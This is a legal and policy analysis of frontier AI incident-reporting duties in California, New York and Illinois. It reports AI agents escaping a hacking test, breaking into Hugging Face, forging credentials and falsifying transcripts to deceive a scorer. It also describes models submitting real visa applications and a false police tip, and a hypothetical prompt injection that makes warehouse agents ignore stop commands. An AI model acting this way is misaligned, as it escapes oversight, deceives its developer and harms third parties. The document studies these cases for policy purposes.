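The three acts require the developer to report, but they do not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Under ordinary agency law, a company is generally treated as knowing what its employees and agents learn in the course of their work, if the information matters to their duties. The federal breach rule for health data, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), makes this explicit. It treats a company as having discovered a breach once any member of its workforce or any agent, other than the person who committed it, knows of it.

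If courts took the same approach to the frontier AI laws, an engineer on the safety team could start the clock by reading about a reportable injury, even without telling a manager. Lawyers are agents of the company they advise, so a developer couldn't keep the clock from starting by letting only its lawyers investigate. Legal privilege might protect their advice, but it would not change the date the company learned the facts.

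It is harder to say whether outside firms are the developer's agents. A bug-bounty platform that a developer pays to receive and check reports is probably the developer's agent for that work. If a report includes evidence of an injury, the clock could start while the report is still in the platform's queue. The argument is weaker if the platform only forwards messages. An independent evaluator may not be an agent, in which case the developer learns of an incident only when the evaluator tells it.

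Some bounty programs designate researchers as the company's agents so that they fall under the good-faith exception in breach laws. But if a researcher is an agent for every purpose, the developer might be treated as knowing what the researcher knows, even before receiving a report. A court could well limit the designation to breach law, and a developer can make that more likely by writing the limit into the program's terms.

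### Whether slow triage postpones the duty

A developer with a popular bounty program may have a long queue of reports waiting for triage, or sorting by urgency. Whether the wait postpones the duty to report depends on what the developer already knows.

If nobody at the company has learned of any harm, slow triage probably postpones the duty to report. None of the three acts starts the clock when a developer should have known of an incident, whereas HIPAA's rule treats a breach as discovered on the first day the company would have known of it by using reasonable diligence. Under the AI laws, a developer could therefore leave an email unread for three weeks, find evidence of an injury in it, and still report on time. It might also confirm a jailbreak but never search its logs for misuse, and so never learn that it had anything to report.

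A large developer that behaved like this could violate a different part of the law. California and New York require it to follow its own safety framework, including the part on identifying incidents. If it had committed in that framework to reviewing urgent reports within two days, a three-week delay would be a violation even if the incident report was on time. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework.

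New York's Department of Financial Services has also punished a company that stopped investigating too soon. In 2021 the lender Residential Mortgage Services agreed to pay $1.5 million. It had known since 2019 that an intruder had got into an employee's email account, but it had not checked whether the account held customers' private data or reported the breach. That case arose under Part 500, not the AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the Department may seek a leading role in AI regulation like the one it has in cybersecurity.

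Once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, further triage does not stop the clock in Illinois and probably does not in New York. The developer can file on time without a full explanation because all three acts let it amend the report later. The first report requires little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Unlike a CIRCIA report, it does not have to describe the vulnerability.

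### The 24-hour duty

All three states set a shorter deadline for critical safety incidents that put someone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. Once the developer discovers the danger, it has 24 hours to disclose the incident to a suitable authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This need not be the office that receives ordinary incident reports, so one call to the right police force could satisfy all three 24-hour requirements, though the developer should still file the ordinary reports.

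Under the acts, the disclosure must also be "as required by law", a phrase they leave undefined. A developer could argue that the duty applies only if another law already requires the disclosure. The 24-hour rule would then add almost nothing, so a court would probably look for another meaning. For example, the phrase could mean that the developer must follow any other rules on how to make the disclosure.

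### A jailbreak reported on 3 March 2027

Suppose a large developer sells AI agents that run on its frontier model and drive warehouse vehicles. A researcher finds text that makes an agent ignore its operator's commands, including the command to stop. The text also works as a prompt injection when hidden in a delivery note that the agent reads.

1. On Wednesday 3 March, day 0, the researcher emails the passage to the developer.
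2. On Saturday 6 March, day 3, the developer's engineers reproduce the effect.
3. On Friday 12 March, day 9, they find in their logs that someone sent a delivery note containing the passage to a warehouse in Ohio on 1 March. A vehicle there kept moving after its operator ordered it to stop. The logs do not show whether it hit anyone.
4. At 10 a.m. on Monday 15 March, day 12, the warehouse's owner tells the developer that the vehicle broke a worker's foot.

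The injury probably makes this a loss of control causing bodily injury, which is reportable in all three states. If a criminal had instead used a jailbroken chatbot to plan an assault, one injury would probably not have been enough to start a reporting deadline.

| Day | What the developer knows | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher reports a jailbreak | Not started | Not started | Not started |
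| 3 | The jailbreak works | Not started | Not started | Not started |
| 9 | Someone used it, and a vehicle ignored a command to stop | Not started | Probably not started | Probably not started |
| 12 | The vehicle injured a worker | Starts; report due 30 March (day 27) | Starts; report due 10 a.m. on 18 March (day 15) | Starts; report due 10 a.m. on 18 March (day 15) |

Day 9 is the most debatable. The developer knows that it or its customer lost control of a vehicle, but not that anyone was hurt. If the logs also contained the operator's request for an ambulance, the developer would have good reason to believe the vehicle had injured someone. New York's and Illinois's deadlines would then fall on day 12. California's could fall on day 24, if a well-founded belief counts as discovery.

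The developer's knowledge could also be split between departments. Suppose a customer-support worker had received a complaint about the broken foot on day 5, without hearing about the jailbreak or the ignored command. By day 9 the company as a whole would have had both pieces of information, though no employee connected them until day 12. Courts have disagreed about whether to add employees' knowledge together. If a court did so here, the deadlines in New York and Illinois would expire also on day 12.

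In New York, the developer might also rely on the date of its determination. If its lawyers decided at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 17 March that the event qualified, it could claim that its deadline was 10 a.m. on Saturday 20 March, though the state would probably insist on a Thursday deadline.

The 24-hour duty depends on whether the danger continues. If the developer learned on day 12 that the same delivery note had reached other warehouses, where vehicles were still running, it would have to alert a suitable authority by 10 a.m. on Tuesday 16 March. If it had already blocked the passage everywhere, the incident would probably no longer pose an imminent risk.

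California's extra 12 days would hardly help this developer, because it must explain the incident to New York and Illinois by Thursday anyway. Kilpatrick predicted that companies might design their procedures around New York's shorter deadline for this reason.

### Reports from the finder and the public

The researcher can also report directly to the states, because all three acts require a reporting channel open to the public as well as developers. New York's Department of Financial Services has confirmed that the public will be able to report incidents once the law is in effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In each state, officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

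These channels are for critical safety incidents, and anyone filing a report must explain why the event qualifies. The researcher in the example could not have done so on day 0, because they had found a flaw but no injury. The injured worker or the warehouse's owner could have reported the accident as soon as it happened, two days before the researcher's email and two weeks before the developer heard of the injury. However, they might not have known that a frontier model was involved or why the vehicle failed to stop.

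A developer would still have to report an incident even if a member of the public had already reported it. But the public report could start the developer's reporting clock if state officials passed on the details when they contacted the company. It would also give the state a dated account to compare with when the developer says it learned of the injury.

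## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the proposals that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion injured nobody, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it under SB 53. Their conclusion started a dispute over whether developers should report dangerous events before anyone suffers serious harm.

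### From a hacking test to another company's servers

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. ExploitGym is a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The agents worked in isolated environments, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Most of the agents behind the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

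Some of the exercises may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They contacted one another through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, reached the internet and began attacking outside systems.

OpenAI let investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study the agents' records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

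| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access during training |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, then resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
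| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports |

Hugging Face had therefore stopped the attack and told the public about it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The late-May warning became public only in OpenAI's August report. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood the significance of what the earlier team had seen.

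### The deception category, condition by condition

Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident are easy to rule out because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, and the known losses were far below $1 billion. The fourth category covers a frontier model that deceives its developer, and it applies only if several conditions are met.

In July, when only the first public accounts were available, Arnold and Llerena assessed whether the intrusion met those conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, because the agents got around its restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might just have been using every available means to finish the task. Nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

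The deception must also take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition probably favors the state, because ExploitGym measures hacking skill, and Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that OpenAI had designed its test to provoke an attack on a real company. The exception is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

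Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was the last, that the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that can hack without help is more dangerous than one that can't, but they pointed out that most improvements in AI make the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious. In their view, this intrusion, which did limited damage, fell far short of a disaster large enough to count under the act.

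They also objected to the category more broadly, because the law makes a report depend on information that the report was supposed to produce. A developer may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether a model was deceiving it or whether the risk has risen.

All of this applies only if a frontier model was involved. Arnold and Llerena described both of OpenAI's models as frontier models, and OpenAI has said the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the computing threshold excluded the break-in, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said it did, SB 53 did not require a report, however deceptive the agents were.

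### What the falsified records change

METR's August report answers one question that Arnold and Llerena had to leave open. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record so that they appeared to run one command while actually running another. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

METR also revised the early account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Many already had a way to produce the right answers but believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate.

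The agents therefore used deceptive techniques. It is less certain that they used them to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", as the act requires. Whenever METR found an agent explaining why it wanted to alter its transcript, the agent was trying to fool the scorer, not a person. OpenAI could argue that a scorer only measures performance and is not a safety control. The state could reply that a false transcript misleads everyone who later relies on it, including staff investigating an incident.

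The agents hoped to defeat a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include one. That may not matter, since the act does not clearly require the deception to succeed. The falsified entries METR found were also small tests of the method, although METR could not rule out larger ones it had missed.

OpenAI's own account gives the state a better example. On 13 July, agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal services. A forged credential deceives the system that checks it, and that system is one of the developer's controls.

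The agents' failure to alert OpenAI would add little to the state's case. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) noted that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI and none did. Failing to report another agent is not obviously a deceptive technique, and the act does not require models to report information unprompted.

It remains difficult to say whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that nobody directed, so it would struggle to argue that the event showed no increase in risk. But it could still deny that the increase was material, on the grounds that the danger came largely from an unusual test setup. It found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym tests when they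 ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software.

The later findings make a duty to report more plausible but don't settle it. If both models involved in the deception were below the computing threshold, there was no duty. If either was above it, whether there was a duty depends mainly on how large an increase in catastrophic risk "materially" requires.

In the sixth test case, a model escapes a hacking test and reads an unrelated company's files, but nothing suggests that it falsified records or otherwise deceived its developer. On those facts, the developer would not have to report the escape to California, New York or Illinois.

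### California's position at the August hearing

The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the intrusion on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the event "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its findings on the falsified records 16 days later.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, since some incidents, such as the theft of payroll records, have nothing to do with the company's models. But Cal OES didn't explain in the statement why an intrusion by the developer's own models should not be reportable either.

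Committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The law makes this hard to judge from outside, because a developer with no reportable incidents looks the same as one that failed to report them.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047's definition included models acting on their own, but the state would still have had to show that the event increased the risk of a critical harm, which is close to SB 53's weakest point.

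A report under SB 53 might not have given the state much information anyway, since the act requires so little detail. Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would need to know, including how secure the test environment was, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI answered some of these questions voluntarily in August. It also notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

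### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' working systems. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The law also did not cover a May incident, revealed months later by Reuters, in which agents linked to OpenAI took over a German website.

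Anthropic disclosed more cases in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October.

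Neither case fits the California definition. The applications injured nobody, and Anthropic's account does not suggest that the model was trying to get around its monitoring. The false tip misled the police, not the developer. SB 53 would therefore have set no deadline for reporting either case, even if Anthropic had noticed it on the first day.

### Whether reports should come before harm

Supporters of earlier reporting argue that the present threshold brings reports when they are least useful, because a government would learn that an AI model had helped kill 50 people without a report from the developer. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. Their suggestions include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would always require reports of loss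 of control and model theft, even if nobody had been harmed.

OpenAI's team noticed unauthorized internet access by a model in late May 2026. If California had required developers to report such access within 15 days of discovering it, a report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. State officials could then have asked whether OpenAI had contained the problem before it ran more hacking tests.

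That outcome would have depended on OpenAI recognizing the event as reportable. Some of its staff knew about the message board, but the people responsible for the July response did not understand its importance. A wider legal definition would not have fixed this by itself, but it would have given the team that noticed the activity a reason to tell the company's lawyers.

Opponents have three main worries, the first of which is the volume of reports. Businesses raised it when CISA drafted its rule for critical infrastructure, and Cal OES's remark about "every cybersecurity incident" reflects a similar concern. An office with a few specialists could miss a serious warning among hundreds of minor ones.

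How strong this objection is depends on which kinds of events the law would make reportable. California's governor has referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and an office could read that many reports. But METR found at least 96 transcripts with clear signs of falsified records in a single investigation, so a law that counted each transcript separately would produce many reports about one event. Jailbreaks would be even harder to manage, because users constantly find new ones and many have trivial effects.

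A careful definition of a near miss would help. Voluntary federal guidance published in October defines a "control near-miss" as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's restrictions. Hoefer notes that the guidance excludes actions that an attacker directs through a prompt injection. A law built on this definition would cover many escapes but few jailbreaks.

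The second worry is that developers would test less. Demanding tests reveal more alarming behavior than easy ones, so a reporting duty could make the companies that run them look worse. METR raised a related concern about its own investigation, writing that its report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in future and that this risk had influenced its drafting decisions.

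Arnold and Llerena accept that badly designed rules can have this effect. If a duty applies only to what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a developer can avoid reporting by assessing less. They would therefore combine wider reporting with minimum requirements. They also suggest letting companies submit some information periodically, or in anonymous and aggregated form. GovAI recommends trying safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection when they report candidly and early.

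Without such protection, a candid report carries legal risk. Hoefer points out that a description of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep the description short.

The third worry is that trade secrets or dangerous details would leak. A full report on an escape could describe an unreleased model, the company's network and weaknesses it had not yet fixed. Supporters reply that the law can keep reports confidential. But Arnold and Llerena also want states to share what they learn with federal agencies, allied governments and, where appropriate, the public. Wider sharing would make reports more useful but also increase the risk of a leak, and the proposals so far have not resolved that conflict.

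These objections are stronger against detailed reports within 72 hours than against a short, confidential notice followed by a fuller account once the developer has dealt with the problem. They are also weaker for an escape into another company's network than for a jailbreak, because the other company has already suffered an intrusion, while a jailbreak may involve only a researcher and a chatbot.

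### Proposals to change California's law

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI developer to ask for changes.

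OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify. The word "could" suggests that a near miss would too, for example if OpenAI stopped an agent just before it entered another company's network.

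A jailbreak of a public chatbot would not qualify, because the amendment is aimed at what models do before release. An agent that escaped its test but threatened only OpenAI's own systems would not qualify either, though OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models getting around internal security. It is less clear whether a dangerous capability would qualify. A model that breaks into a realistic imitation of a corporate network has shown that it could do the same to a real one, but "conduct" more naturally means an action that puts an actual third party at risk.

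The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. The governor's deadline for signing the year's bills was 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, his administration was still recommending wider incident reporting as a future step.

On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. Its summary calls on California to ensure that the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents", and it treats how incident reports are sorted as one of the state's main design choices. The summary does not mention jailbreaks or near misses. The guide could influence how Cal OES handles reports, particularly since one of its writers now works there, but Cal OES cannot add a category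 to the statute.

After the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies in September to develop new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, issued on 18 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, call for expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents escapes from tests as a reason for the changes but does not specify which new events developers would have to report.

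Escapes like OpenAI's are therefore the most likely addition to California's law. Jailbreaks are less likely to be added unless legislators return to the broader approach of SB 1047, which covered critical failures of a model's safeguards. The table compares the proposals, including GovAI's recommendation that reporting laws cover near misses during training, evaluation and internal use.

| Proposal | Would a jailbreak nobody has misused be reportable? | Would a near miss be reportable? |
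|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena, July | Possibly, if it showed a serious safety failure | Yes, if it revealed something important about the risks |
| OpenAI, August | No | Probably, if a model nearly breached an outsider's systems |
| GovAI, September | Probably not | Yes |
| Carnegie Endowment, November | Not specified | Not specified |
| California, November | Not specified | Not specified, though escapes prompted the recommendations |

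GovAI's proposal would exclude most privately reported jailbreaks because they haven't come close to harming anyone. If a criminal uses a jailbreak to start an attack and the developer stops it in time, that could count as a near miss.

### Federal bills and the preemption of state laws

Members of Congress have made three substantial proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

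These powers could let the government learn of a jailbreak or a near miss, though they would not themselves make either reportable. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and an evaluator might find a universal jailbreak while deciding whether to grant it. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a model escape from a test without waiting for a report. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could have relied on such a rule, although liability arises only after the damage.

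Congress can preempt state laws, which means replacing them or barring states from enforcing them. It has not done so for frontier AI, and none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The Next Web reported that the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own. Some AI companies were pushing to overturn most state AI laws as recently as late 2025, according to Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

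OpenAI now wants states to adopt compatible protections first, which would eventually become a national standard. It calls this strategy "reverse federalism". Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects a chance to pass a national law in early 2027, after a new Congress arrives. SB 53 remains in force. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, reporting duties in New York and Illinois will begin on 1 January 2027. They will use the same four categories, which California officials found did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

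## What state offices do with the reports

From January 2027, developers will report critical safety incidents to different authorities in California, New York and Illinois. California sends these reports to its emergency agency, and New York sends them to a new office inside its financial regulator. Illinois requires developers to report to both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General. How useful a report is depends on what these offices are allowed to ask the developer and whom they are allowed to tell.

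### Filing with Cal OES

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. It takes AI reports through an online portal linked from its cybersecurity center's page. Cal OES says both frontier developers and members of the public can file there confidentially.

Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, in the text on Counsel Stack, lists four items that a report must include:

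1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short and plain statement describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

In the warehouse example, hidden text made a vehicle ignore an order to stop, and the vehicle broke a worker's foot. The developer could cover all four items in a few sentences. It would not have to quote the hidden text, or say how many customers run the same agent or whether it had fixed the flaw. Cal OES would learn that someone was hurt but might not know enough to tell other warehouses what to look for.

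Cal OES must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's, probably because anyone with a complaint about a chatbot can file one. The section doesn't define "review", set a deadline for it or require any action afterwards. If the injured worker reported the accident before the developer knew of it, Cal OES wouldn't have to read that report.

### What Cal OES cannot do

Nothing in section 22757.13 lets Cal OES demand more facts from a developer. The office can ask for the developer's logs, but the developer can decline. If the developer later discovers that the same flaw has injured ten more people, it "may" amend its first report but doesn't have to, though each new injury could be a separate incident that it must report. Other reporting laws require companies to provide more information after the first report. Under Part 500, a bank must answer the New York Department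 of Financial Services' questions, and CISA's proposed rule for critical infrastructure would require supplemental reports.

Cal OES cannot fine anyone either. Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalty. Cal OES may pass a late or uninformative report to the Attorney General, but the section doesn't require it to.

The office also has no power to widen the definition of a critical safety incident. The section authorizes it to make regulations only about federal standards that developers could follow instead. Governor Newsom has therefore looked to the legislature. His order of 18 September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), asked for recommendations on amending the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically those that large developers had recently disclosed. The Government Operations Agency had to consult Cal OES in preparing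 the recommendations.

Outside auditors may eventually supply facts that Cal OES can't demand. The same order gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI systems for safety risks under a law Newsom had signed earlier that month. He also asked whether the state should require large developers to host these organizations in their labs and have them check safety frameworks and risk assessments. If a model escaped from a test and the company did not recognize the escape as serious, an on-site auditor could still notice it. But the auditor would help Cal OES only if the state also required it to share its findings.

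### California's first annual report

Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, lists due dates through 2038.

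The report should give the first official indication of how much developers have used the portal. Neither that entry nor Cal OES's page on the law gives the number of reports received so far or the number of staff assigned to read them.

The number of incidents in the report doesn't by itself show whether developers are complying with the law. The report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it would not count a submission from the public that nobody had opened. It also need not include events below the legal threshold, and Cal OES has already judged the Hugging Face intrusion to be one of these.

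A small number of incidents would also make anonymity hard to preserve. Cal OES could describe 200 incidents by type without identifying anyone, but if it reviewed only two and one involved a warehouse vehicle, readers could probably guess the developer. The office might then publish little more than the count.

### New York's DIGIT office

New York's act makes the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, responsible for handling the reports. On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. He had a little over three months to prepare before the first reports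 could arrive.

DIGIT opened its website for developers, the RAISE Portal, on 10 November. Large frontier developers must register there by 1 January 2027. SB 53 does not require registration, so California has to work out for itself which companies its law covers. Bot Mutiny notes that neither New York's statute nor the state's announcement names a company. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those that will have to register.

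New York's registration list will omit some developers that must report incidents. For example, a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million doesn't have to register but does have to report incidents, so DIGIT may first hear of the company when it reports one.

DIGIT could use its general rulemaking power to ask for facts that California's form omits, such as the flaw behind an incident and whether other customers remain exposed. Such a rule would be easier to defend than one making jailbreaks reportable, because it would add detail to reports that developers must already file without changing the legislature's definition of a reportable incident.

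Some reports will have little detail for a good reason: the developer may know little about the incident. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can alter the model and run it where the developer can't see it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the terms Hochul announced when she signed the act. Under those terms, a developer reporting an incident with such a model could describe the limits of its knowledge. For example, if someone strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and uses it to run a machine that injures a worker, the developer may know only what it has read in the news, and it could say so in its report.

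DIGIT must also report every year on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. Its first report is due in 2028, a year after California's.

### Penalties and the Attorney General's new unit

DIGIT can impose penalties only for certain violations involving disclosures or assessments, the fees that large developers pay to fund the state's oversight. If a large developer fails to file a required incident report, the Attorney General can sue instead, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The Attorney General can also sue over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

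New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer that failed to report three incidents could owe up to $7 million in New York, compared with $3 million in California. Either sum is small for a company with billions in revenue, which might worry more about harm to its reputation or a state investigation into why it didn't report the incidents.

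On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a team for these cases, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, and James said hiring was under way. The unit will also help investigators elsewhere in the office and draft policy proposals.

The unit may learn of unreported incidents from employees. Spangler reported that James's office publicized a whistleblower portal in September for technology workers who know of dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. The state's AI act adds no protections for these workers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests this is probably because New York already has general whistleblower laws that may apply.

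| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Registration | None | Large developers, by 1 January 2027 |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept federal standards | General |
| Penalty for a missing report | Up to $1 million, if the Attorney General sues a large developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, if the Attorney General sues a large developer |
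| Public records requests | Incident reports exempt | Incident reports exempt |
| First annual report | 1 January 2027 | 2028 |

New York may also find flaws without waiting for a report. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a center for independent safety testing of frontier models (PYMNTS, *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline*, 2026). It will draw on institutions across the state. If its testers found a universal jailbreak, they could tell officials, even though the developer would have no duty to report it.

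A proposed second New York law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to examine how developers build their models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026). It could also limit the computing resources developers use.

### Illinois

Illinois's emergency management agency has much the same role as Cal OES. Developers must also report to the Attorney General, who enforces the law and so will receive each report directly. Once the state's audit requirement begins in 2028, an auditor who finds an unreported incident in a company's records could ask why the company didn't report it to the state.

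### Who else may see a report

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so neither journalists nor companies that use the model involved can obtain one by request. The exemption doesn't stop the developer from publishing its own report or protect the developer's underlying logs and emails if someone sues.

Unlike CIRCIA, Section 22757.13 does not limit penalizing a company because of its own report. If a California developer admits in an incident report that it ignored its own safety framework, the report could give the Attorney General the first evidence for a case.

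Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. For example, if a model had helped someone work on a pathogen, Cal OES could send the report to California's health department, but it would first have to weigh whether the report could help someone else do the same.

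Other states' offices are not on the list. "State agencies" most naturally means California's own, and a developer could argue that legislators excluded everyone else by naming the recipients. Cal OES could reasonably disagree, because the section doesn't expressly forbid other transfers and California's public records law generally lets an agency give confidential material to another government body that agrees to keep it confidential.

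The law lets only staff who need the information see the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and the provision for sending reports elsewhere doesn't mention them. The summaries are therefore harder to share than incident reports, although they are the documents most likely to describe a dangerous capability before anyone has been hurt.

### Using a financial regulators' platform

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan writes that some of the worst risks may appear while a model is still inside the company, where developers often run more advanced systems with fewer safeguards. A state without a frontier AI law has no right to ask about those systems. If New York shared what it received, that state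 could at least prepare.

The idea suits New York because DIGIT belongs to a financial regulator. State banking departments already exchange confidential information about companies that operate in several states, and the Department of Financial Services has long done so. California and Illinois would fit less easily because their emergency agencies are not financial regulators and would probably need separate permission to use the platform.

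Sharing reports would help most if the states had different information. At first, a developer reporting an incident will probably send nearly the same few sentences to all three states. But New York may later issue a rule requiring more detail, and a member of the public may report to only one state. An official who could see all the reports might notice that two injuries in different places came from the same flaw.

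Confidentiality is the main difficulty in sharing reports between states. Once a report reaches another state, that state's public records law may govern who can read it, and a state with no frontier AI law may have no exemption for such documents. New York could limit sharing to states that have a suitable exemption, or it could send a summary that omits the developer's name and the method of attack.

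California's law plainly allows the state to share reports with Washington, but state officials may hesitate to send evidence of how their laws are working to a government that wants to overturn some of them. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy".

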